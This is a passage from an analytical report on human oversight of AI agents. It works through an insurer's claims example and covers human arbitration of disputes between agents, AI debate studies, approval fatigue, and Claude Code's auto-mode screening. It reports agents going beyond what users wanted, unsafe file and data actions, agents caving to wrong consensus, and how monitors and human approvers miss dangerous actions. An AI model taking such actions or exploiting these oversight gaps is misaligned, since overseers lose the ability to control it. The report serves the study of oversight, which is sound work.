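Let p be the share of plans with a costly fault, s the share of those faults that the adviser repairs, h the share of correct plans that she spoils, and L the loss from a bad plan. Advice on individual plans then pays when

p × s × L − (1 − p) × h × L > cost of the advice

Suppose that faulty plans cause a quarter of the insurer's errors, so p is 1%, and that each of these errors costs $500. An adviser who repairs 60% of the faulty plans saves $3 a claim, which only just covers her time. If she also spoils one correct plan in 200, that costs the insurer $2.48 a claim. If she repaired only 13%, the best result for the currency errand, she would save at most 65 cents a claim, and only if she never spoiled a plan.

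Advice is much more likely to be worth its cost when many claims share the plan. A fault that affects 1% of claims costs $5,000 over 1,000 claims, so spending $30 on advice is worthwhile if the team leader has more than a 0.6% chance of finding and fixing it. But her own mistakes can affect just as many claims, so the insurer should first test the changed plan on some old claims. A shared plan is much like an expert-written procedure in this respect, and it too goes out of date.

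For a user's correction to carry over, the planner also has to reuse the plan as she left it. Magentic-UI can rerun a saved plan for the same task. For a new task, it uses the saved plan as guidance for writing another, which may omit her correction.

### Early advice or late correction?

Mozannar and colleagues argue that it takes much less effort to clear up a misunderstanding before the agents start than to correct it afterwards. In their example, a planner intends to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, but the user knows that only the manufacturer's site officially sells it, so she can see the fault in the plan before the agents act on it.

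The site visits are a similar case. With 30 visits a day, checking the policy before each one saves the insurer about $115 a day, so half an hour of the team leader's time pays for itself on the first day. If she notices the problem only after a surveyor has been to the house, the insurer has already spent the $80.

Early advice is worth less when the work is cheap and easy to repeat. Reading a policy again costs the agents a few cents, so the insurer can let them try and check the result. He, Demartini and Gadiraju suggest having the agent simulate the whole task first, so a person can see the outcome before deciding whether to step in. The insurer could run its agents up to the final payment without releasing any money. A wrong deductible would then show up as a wrong amount, which is easier to spot than a missing detail in a plan.

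Some problems with a plan appear only during execution, after the adviser has read it. Suppose the surveyor finds that the beams of the collapsed roof had been rotting for years, so the storm may not be the main cause. The plan for storm damage no longer fits, but the team leader couldn't have learned this from the photographs or the policy. *Plan-Then-Execute* participants had the same difficulty, because they couldn't change the plan once execution had started. Three of the 13 people who used AMBIPOM avoided it by running the plan early and editing it in response to failures, while the other ten tried to perfect the plan first.

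The insurer can't run a site visit just to see what fails, but it can ask for advice later. Cocoa pauses when it reaches a step the user has assigned to herself, and she can then change the later steps. If the insurer put such a pause after each of its 30 daily site visits, the team leader would see the surveyor's findings before the system ordered any repairs. At three minutes a claim and a two-hour wait, this would cost $5 a claim, or $150 a day.

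## Can a person settle a dispute between agents?

After the surveyor reports rotten beams, two agents may disagree about why the roof collapsed. The document agent may still attribute the collapse to the storm, which the policy covers, while the damage-estimating agent attributes it to years of decay, which the policy excludes. A person can let the claim proceed by picking one of these findings, but whether she is right depends on what the agents disagree about and what she can check.

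### What a verdict can establish

Agents can disagree because one has made a factual error, they lack information, their goals conflict, or the question has no agreed answer.

| Source of the dispute | Example | What a person's verdict can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | One agent reads the deductible as $300, the other as $500 | Which figure is right, if she opens the policy |
| Missing information | Storm or decay, when nobody has inspected the beams | That someone must inspect them, since any other verdict is a guess |
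| Conflicting goals | A fraud-checking agent holds a payment that the payment agent must make within 24 hours | Which goal comes first in this case |
| Values | Whether a family with a baby should be paid before people who claimed earlier | What the insurer will do, but not that it is the right thing to do |

It can be hard to tell factual disputes between agents from non-factual ones. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), two graders sorted agents' disagreements into factual ones, about what the agents perceived or which moves were legal, and non-factual ones, such as disputes over strategy. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the graders' agreement was 0.70 for the factual type and 0.48 for the non-factual type. Non-factual disputes also became more common as the models became more capable.

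Agents are poor at noticing that they each hold different evidence. *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (2025) tested six models on tasks that a group could solve only if its members shared facts that only one of them knew, and the models failed in ways similar to human groups. An arbitrator should find out what each agent has seen before deciding which one is right.

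When a dispute is about values, replacing the person with an LLM can make a choice look like a finding. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) gave five models questions that divide people, such as moral dilemmas and matters of taste. The models were fairly neutral when they answered directly, but took sides much more often as judges or debaters, even though the prompts allowed a neutral answer or a tie. A person takes sides too, but the insurer can authorise her to make the choice and hold her responsible for it.

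The agents' reasoning may help identify such questions. *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans* examines five agents that moderate hate speech from different perspectives. Its hypothesis is that when agents reason alike but reach different verdicts, their disagreement reflects a real conflict of values rather than a mistake. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) turns this idea into rules for when a system should decide, seek more information or call in a person. In its content-moderation check, the pattern of similar reasoning and different verdicts matched disagreement among people most closely.

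### From disagreement to verdict

The document agent attributes a ceiling stain to last week's storm, and the damage-estimating agent attributes it to a slow leak. Before a person can settle the dispute, the system has to notice it. Comparing the text of the two answers isn't enough, because "$2,700" and "2,700 dollars" are the same estimate. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a model for this step, with instructions to ignore differences in phrasing but not in names, dates or numbers. The insurer should compare the answers before the agents discuss the claim, because one agent may simply give in.

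Some disputes can be settled without a person. In *DiscoUQ* (2026), five agents answer independently, and a model then scores how far the majority and minority rely on the same evidence and whether the minority has introduced anything new. If the minority cites a photograph that the majority never opened, the system can show the majority the photograph and ask again.

If the dispute remains, a model summarises it. The summary should give each agent's answer and evidence, and the point the dispute depends on. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this point the crux. It can be a disputed premise, a step in the reasoning or a smaller question. For the stain, the crux may be whether it was there before the storm, and an old photograph of the kitchen could settle that.

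The arbitrator then sees both sides at equal length and in random order, with links to the photographs and the policy. She should be able to answer "storm", "leak", "neither" or "not enough information".

The system records her verdict, her reason, the evidence she used and how confident she is. Confidence predicts accuracy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people who had read a debate between AI models were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 74.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. The insurer could therefore send the less confident verdicts to a second person.

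Finally, the planner has to use the verdict. HILA's agents could replace an expert's answer with their own, so it is safer to store "cause: slow leak" as a fixed entry in the claim file and rerun only the steps that depend on it. The entry applies to only one stain, so a dispute that comes up every week needs a general rule.

### Can someone who doesn't know the answer help?

*Position: Human Don't need to Know the Answer to Help*, a paper at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, argues that a person need not be an expert to settle a dispute between agents. Agents with correct reasoning can give way to agents with wrong reasoning. To address this, the paper proposes that an LLM summarise the disagreement and offer a person two options. The person's intuitive choice then steers the rest of the agents' debate.

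According to the paper's abstract, the method is low-cost and produces more accurate outcomes, even with non-experts. The abstract omits the tasks, participants, baselines and size of the gain, so it doesn't show how much a person improves accuracy compared with a coin toss or a vote among the same agents. The proposal also depends on two assumptions that other research can test.

Choosing between two agents' answers assumes that one of the answers is right. Jiang and colleagues ensured this in their experiment by keeping only the questions that exactly one of two models answered correctly. An insurer can't filter its claims that way. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions that they used as one of their tests, leading models at the time scored about 20–40%. Two models that each score 40% must both be wrong on at least a fifth of the questions, and a person choosing between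 their answers would be wrong on those too. Both answers can also be partly right, as when a stain comes from an old leak that a storm made worse.

The other assumption is that the summary is fair. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people questioned a single adviser, who sometimes defended a wrong answer. People made many of their errors because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A summariser has no side to defend, but if it omits the date on a photograph, the arbitrator is just as badly informed. The insurer can measure the effect of such omissions by giving some officers the summaries of 50 old disputes and others the full files. At six minutes a file, reading the full files would cost $300.

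### How accurate are people who judge AI debates?

In debate experiments, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one, which is close to a person settling a dispute between agents. Researchers developed debate so that people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that were typically 7,000 tokens long. The judges could not read the stories and saw only the models' arguments, limited to 900 words in total, and quotations that software had checked against the text. In the comparison condition, a single model argued for one answer and the judge could question it.

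| What the judge had | Human judges | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Two models arguing opposite sides | 88% | 76% |
| One model arguing one side | 78% | 54% |
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |

The human result is close to the 89% that Khan and colleagues give as a lower bound for people who can read the text. But the conditions were favourable. Every question had one clear answer, the quotations were reliable, and the 21 judges had passed training and selection. The lone model argued for the wrong answer half the time, so the 78% doesn't show how people would do with a model set up to give correct answers.

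Selecting more persuasive arguments made LLM judges more accurate when two models argued and less accurate when only one did. This is a good reason to show the arbitrator both sides, because a better model can make a one-sided case for a wrong answer more convincing.

Carro and colleagues ran a similar test with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 people. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life, and the debaters had no hidden text to quote. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Among people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single model argued one side, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

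The later study confirms that hearing both sides can correct people, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% they would get by guessing. The drop from 88% can't be attributed to stronger models alone, because the questions, the judges and the available evidence also changed. For the insurer, access to evidence is the easiest of these to control, and an arbitrator who can read the policy doesn't have to rely on which agent argues better.

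People's existing beliefs also affect how much a debate helps them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found that debate raised accuracy on COVID-19 claims by up to 15.2 percentage points among judges with mainstream beliefs. Sceptical judges who had initially misjudged claims improved by 4.7 points. An officer who assumes that most water damage comes from neglect may likewise need more than a good argument to change her mind.

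### A person, another model or a vote?

Three studies allow a comparison between people and LLMs as judges of debates.

| Study | Human judges | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 88% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 70.1% | 69.8%, or 78.5% with human-like personas |
| Carro and colleagues | 57.6% | 79–96% (five commercial models) |

The title of the paper by Carro and colleagues refers to improvement, so it doesn't contradict the last row. The five commercial models already scored 85–93% before they read a debate, probably because they knew much of the material. Debate significantly improved only one of them, GPT-5.2, which went from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although this could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

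These results suggest using an LLM judge when it has the relevant knowledge and a person when they have evidence or authority that the model lacks. The model may well be more accurate than a payments officer about a published building standard, but the officer can call a policyholder back to settle a dispute about what she said on the phone.

LLM judges also have biases that a second model may make worse. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge preferred the same answer when the two answers swapped places. One model's verdict stayed the same in 77.2% of cases when it judged alone, but in 59.4% after a round of debate with a critic model. A separate model that read several independent verdicts and wrote its own was less biased. The insurer can run the swap test on its own LLM judge and send a dispute to a person whenever the verdict changes with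 the order.

A vote is simpler, though it needs at least three agents. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) cites a NeurIPS 2025 study in which voting alone produced most of the gains that people attribute to debate among agents. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) cites earlier research in which debate didn't consistently beat a vote or a single well-prompted model. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) let agents vote and call a stronger supervising model only when the vote produces no winner. In their logic puzzles, the strength and diversity of the models mattered most.

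Adding more copies of the same model does little. Carro and colleagues found no significant difference between panels of three and seven LLM judges. They also found that forcing a panel of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Both figures are low partly because the researchers deliberately gave some judges false beliefs.

It may also be unnecessary to judge each dispute separately. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, LLM judges were right 49.2% of the time after a debate, 57.0% after reading two independent opinions, and 62.1% after the agents had searched for the crux together. Always taking the answer of the stronger model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time. The insurer can check old disputes to find out which agent is usually right about deductibles and which about causes of damage. An arbitrator is useful only if she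 does better than always siding with the agent that is usually right on that kind of question.

### When the agents agree on a mistake

A person arbitrates only when agents disagree, so the arbitrator never sees a mistake that all the agents share. Suppose two agents estimate each repair and each is wrong on 4% of claims. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on fewer than two of the 1,000 daily claims. But if half of each agent's errors come from the same out-of-date price table, both are wrong on at least 20 claims a day. On the claims affected by the table, the agents will agree on the same wrong amount, as would a third agent using that table.

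Discussion can also lead agents that disagreed to settle on a wrong answer. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, one agent started with the right answer to each question and the other with a wrong one. When the agents searched together for the crux of their disagreement, they reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the LLM judge accepted their shared answer in at least 99.5% of those. Yet about 38% of the final answers were wrong, so in most of these failures the agent that had been right changed its answer, and a judge who saw only the final agreement would have no reason to investigate.

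Agreement between agents may not reflect what each would conclude alone. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), scripted peers unanimously asserted a wrong answer, and the internal activity of the models that gave in still contained the fact behind their original answer. Hiding a model's earlier answer from it could also make it give in far more often. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave in on 89% of questions instead of 8%. *Directional Influence and Consensus Formation in Multi-Agent Systems* reports that smaller models mostly defer to larger ones, so agreement between a smaller and a larger model may be little more than the larger one's opinion.

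Agents built on the same model are especially likely to reinforce each other's errors. Bertalanič and Fortuna, in *The Cost of Consensus*, found that on hard tests, copies of a model that debated each other often did worse than one copy working alone. Using different models and personas can help. In the study by Carro and colleagues, discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels with this diversity from 58.3% to 64.3%, but slightly lowered the accuracy of panels of identical models.

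*Silence is Not Consensus* (2025) proposes another remedy, which is to add a dissenting agent to teams of medical agents. This agent disagrees more strongly when the others agree too readily. It would bring some hidden errors to the arbitrator, but it would also create disputes about correct claims, and she would be paid to settle those too.

None of these measures helps if every agent uses the same wrong price table. Somebody has to check a random sample of the claims the agents agree on against a source the agents did not use. If 20 of the 950 undisputed claims contain an error each day, a daily sample of 20 would include about two wrong claims in a five-day week. At six minutes a claim, the sample costs $120 a day. Checking it won't prevent most of the wrong payments, but repeated errors with the same cause would lead the insurer to find the faulty table.

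### Fifty disputes a day

If the agents disagree on 5% of claims, the insurer has 50 disputes a day. At four minutes each, they take 200 minutes of an officer's time, which costs $200 at $60 an hour, or $4 a dispute. The two-hour wait from the earlier example would add $100. Four minutes is barely enough for her to read a full debate, because the 900 words that Khan and colleagues allowed take almost that long at 240 words a minute. A 300-word summary would leave her more than two and a half minutes to look at the evidence.

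An LLM judge could read the same 900 words for less than a cent, at the token prices assumed earlier. A vote costs little more than running the disputed step again. The officer's accuracy matters much more than this difference in price. Suppose the system would otherwise follow the document agent in every dispute and be right in 30 of the 50. At $500 an error, the other 20 would cost $10,000 a day.

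| Who decides the 50 disputes | Share right | Cost of errors per day | Labour and waiting per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document agent, by default | 60% | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Officer who can check the evidence | 80% | $5,000 | $300 | $5,300 |
| Officer who relies on the arguments | 58% | $10,500 | $300 | $10,800 |

The 80% is an assumption, and the 58% is roughly what Carro and colleagues found for people judging alone. The officer covers her cost if she is right only 1.2 percentage points more often than the default, which is less than one extra correct verdict a day. If she is less accurate than the default, arbitration loses money even if her time is free.

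A second and third opinion can be worth buying for the same reason. Carro and colleagues got their best human result, 65.3%, by combining several people's verdicts and giving more weight to the confident ones. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve their accuracy. Three officers voting separately would cost the insurer $600 a day in labour instead of $200, and one more correct verdict a day would cover the extra $400.

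The insurer can also reduce the number of disputes that reach a person. If 20 of the 50 concern a deductible or a date that software can look up in the policy, the officer has 30 left, and her time costs $120 a day.

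## How reliably do people approve agents' actions?

An officer who approves payments has no warning that a particular request may be harmful, whereas one who settles a dispute between agents knows before opening the claim that something in it is in doubt. Nearly every payment request is harmless, and the approving officer's review helps only if she notices the few that aren't.

### Why a rare danger is easy to approve

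An approval prompt shows a person an agent's proposed action and waits for them to allow or refuse it. Much of the evidence on how people answer these prompts comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. A programmer using this mode may answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day.

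Suppose a user answers 100 approval prompts a day, and one in 1,000 is for an action that would do serious damage. She would see a dangerous prompt about once every ten working days on average. For all the others, reading carefully gives the same result as approving at a glance but takes much longer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes approval fatigue to this constant clicking. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research finding that people pay less attention to a warning each time it returns, and that they monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else.

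The approval prompt may also leave out what the user needs to know. For example, it can name a script without showing what the script will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

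Even careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests. To measure what share of dangerous requests reviewers catch, researchers have to know which requests are dangerous, and the simplest way to know is to plant some.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that tested whether people would approve a dangerous command. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

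The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic tried the same commands on auto mode, in which a second model, instead of the user, reviews the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The other counts in the table were calculated from these figures by subtraction.

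| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused only six (5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people too, so a reviewer who sees only what software has allowed may catch even less than 13.6%.

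Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates compare different people. Testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would make the decline look steeper than it was for any one person.

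With this many testers, chance would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. Other limitations matter more. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers trust it to run unattended. The testers were not risking their own projects, and programmers who are may read more carefully. On the other hand, the commands were clearly dangerous, and people who know they are being evaluated may try harder than usual. The published results also omit the experiment's false-alarm rate, and software that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The experiment is good evidence that people miss most dangers when they answer routine prompts in the middle of other work, but weaker evidence for any particular catch rate elsewhere.

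### What users approve in real projects

Anthropic reports that in everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Fatigue may explain part of this difference, but much of it would remain even if everyone read every prompt, because plans give people more reasons to object. A user may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach.

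Many users see fewer prompts than the name "manual mode" suggests. By June 2026, 62% of users had either used the mode that skips all permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A user who has turned off prompts for a type of command has no chance to reject a dangerous one before it runs.

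Anthropic also compared real manual and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety software had flagged these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manual sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

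These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety software flags. Suppose it flagged 1,000 manual sessions, 63 of them harmful (6.3%). If it flagged auto-mode sessions more readily, it might flag 2,625, also with 63 harmful, and the rate would be 2.4% even though the number of harmful sessions was the same. Users also chose their own mode, perhaps based on the task's risk, and nobody outside the company has checked the model's grades. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but can't confirm its result.

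### How closely do people think they look?

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked how often they approved seven types of action without close review. They found that 64% often did this for at least one type. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for contacting the internet or outside services.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Close review of actions matters because some leave no trace in the code, so a reviewer who reads every line may never learn that the agent deleted a file or sent data elsewhere.

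Developers who knew about the risks didn't review actions more closely either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. An insurer therefore shouldn't expect a training session about past accidents to fix careless approval on its own.

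In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70.1% of the software practitioners surveyed reported paying close attention to permission requests. The survey used a convenience sample, and respondents may have misjudged their own attention. Preliminary research with 12 people for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users could describe having reduced their oversight, but often didn't notice it happening.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

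People can supervise an agent without approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (single stretches of the agent's work), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

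Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. In this report's terms, these users move from in the loop to on the loop. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and also found several ways of supervising: limiting the agent in advance, planning with it, watching it work and reviewing the result.

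The interruption data don't show that watching is safer. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Interruptions can also come too late, since a programmer can undo a bad edit, but an officer who notices a wrong transfer on her dashboard may have to ask the recipient to return the money.

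Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Claude classified 35% of these stops as offering a choice between approaches, 13% as clarifying a vague request, 12% as asking for passwords or access, and 11% as seeking approval. These questions can involve a person when she has something to add, but the study didn't check whether the agent stopped at the right moments.

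Based on these findings, Anthropic argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action, because they would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial reason to oppose such rules, but its experiment supports the argument, since someone who approves 86% of clearly dangerous commands provides little safety.

### Checking a finished task

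*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested how well people review a whole task after the agent has finished, rather than answering prompts along the way. It ran three small studies of Magentic-UI, with 12 people in each. In the first, participants saw the full record of each task, including a text description of every action, summaries and screenshots. The agent and its user together failed on one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes and ten of twelve attempts to compare ticket prices at an aquarium.

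The aquarium errors show that a small detail can make an answer wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the users noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but trusted it anyway.

The second study tried three shorter summaries. Participants judged finished answers, two-thirds of them wrong, and could still open the full record.

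| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Short text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake, because a step can go wrong even when the sequence is sensible. The checklist gives the reviewer something to test by listing what must be true of the answer. But each summary came with different questions, which may explain part of the difference.

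For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full record and linked each item to its evidence. Twelve new people judged four answers with this display and four with the original record, and half the answers were wrong.

| | Original record | Record with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
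| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence in accepting a correct answer (1–7) | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Confidence in accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the checklist, but the paper's averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers in both conditions (it doesn't report the count). The small rise in accuracy, two judgements out of 48, therefore came entirely from people accepting more correct answers.

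The change in confidence could do harm by making wrong answers harder to catch. With the original record, people were less confident in the wrong answers they accepted than in the correct ones, so an insurer could have sent low-confidence cases to a second reviewer. With the checklist, they were about equally confident in both. The green ticks may have reassured them, since the display ticked a requirement whenever the agent's record listed it as met. Twelve people are too few to determine how large these effects are.

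### Showing the consequence as well as the command

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better approval prompt helps people refuse unsafe actions. In one example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent puts the raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. Both the tool and the recipient are allowed, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what is in the file.

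Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. They were in four groups of 20, and each group saw a different prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
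| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further. Compared with the log, the adjusted difference was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval includes no effect, ranging from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Stating the consequence made no difference in cases that depended on a chain of several steps, where both groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

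The consequence summaries in the test were correct. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead people, and recommend testing whether reviewers would notice the error. They also expect habit to be the main danger in real use, where unsafe requests are much rarer than one in two. The volunteers knew that their task was to judge requests, while Anthropic's testers came across one dangerous command in the middle of other work. That difference may explain why even the group with the shortest prompt caught 45%, over three times the testers' rate.

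### The insurer's review with a lower catch rate

The table below repeats the earlier break-even calculation with different catch rates. The other inputs are the same, including the $8 cost of each review.

| Source of the catch rate | Catch rate | Saving per claim | Result per day (1,000 claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, stated consequence | 76% | $15.20 | $7,200 gain |
| Original assumption | 60% | $12.00 | $4,000 gain |
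| *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, third study | 54% | $10.80 | $2,800 gain |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 45% | $9.00 | $1,000 gain |
| Anthropic, early in a session | 17% | $3.40 | $4,600 loss |
| Anthropic, all testers | 13.6% | $2.72 | $5,280 loss |
| Anthropic, after 50 prompts | 5% | $1.00 | $7,000 loss |

These figures are only an illustration. Nobody in the three experiments reviewed insurance claims, and an officer who spends six minutes on a claim may well notice more than a tester answering a prompt. The insurer loses most when it pays for careful review but the officer approves claims without reviewing them carefully. If she spent only 20 seconds on each claim, her labour would cost 33 cents instead of $6, and even a 13.6% catch rate would leave a gain of about 39 cents a claim.

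Wrongful refusals also reduce the gains at the top of the table. The volunteers who saw the stated consequence refused 14.2% of harmless requests. If the officer refused them at the same rate, and each refusal cost $50 as before, refusals would cost $6.80 a claim and leave a net gain of about 40 cents. With the short description, refusals would cost $4 a claim and turn the $1 gain into a $3 loss. An insurer that compares approval screens should therefore count both kinds of mistake.

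### Sending fewer requests to people

Asking people for approval less often should reduce fatigue, but it may not be enough. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers caught only 17% of the dangerous commands, well below the 40% needed for the insurer's review to break even. A person who sees one request a day might do better, but the experiment can't show whether they would.

How a system reduces the number of requests also matters. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the usual methods. Letting users permanently approve a type of action saves the most effort but gradually widens what the agent can do unseen. A sandbox, a sealed-off area where the agent can act freely, limits the damage only if somebody has configured it correctly. Approving a whole plan replaces many prompts with one, but participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* often failed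 to recognise a flawed plan. The 2026 paper found that only having software screen each action for risk promises both few interruptions and high security, and it reported that no product had adopted this method.

Auto mode, the default in Claude Code on most individual and team plans since August 2026, comes close to that method. In the original design, as Anthropic describes it, edits inside the user's project and actions that only read files go ahead without a check. A fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision on every other action and leans towards blocking. A slower step then reasons about whatever the filter has flagged. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic's employees, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two steps together blocked 0.4%.

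The same design missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested auto mode with artificial attacks. Auto mode's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements.

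Screening can also make the remaining human decisions easier. Suppose agents attempt 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. At the rates just given, the software would block about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. If a person reviewed only these 48, about one in six would be dangerous instead of one in 1,000, so she would have far more reason to read each request. But she would never see the two dangerous actions that the software let through. In practice, Claude Code usually has the agent look for a safer route after a block, and it returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

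Hossain and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with software that traces where each file came from. With two small models as agents, it cut the number of unsafe actions carried out in 120 runs from 52 to six for one agent and from 58 to seven for the other. Each agent completed only four fewer harmless tasks. The software returns "unknown" when it lacks the evidence to decide, and the researchers suggest sending those cases to a person and naming the missing evidence. When records were incomplete and the software blocked those cases automatically, agents finished only 76.7% of harmless tasks.

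The insurer couldn't assume that the software's 89% or 83% catch rate would apply to its payments. A command that deletes a database is recognisably destructive, but a $2,700 transfer looks the same whether or not the repair estimate is right. Screening could stop a payment to an unknown account, but it would need the policy, the photographs and the price table to find a wrong amount.

Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. Its earlier post also warns that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review there. This advice assumes a reviewer much more careful than the testers were, and neither post reports how many dangers such a reviewer catches. The insurer can measure this for its own large payments by planting claims with a known error and not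 paying them, whatever the officer decides. At $6 a review, 100 planted claims would cost $600 and be enough to estimate the share of errors she catches to within about ten percentage points.

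## Which role is practical in production?

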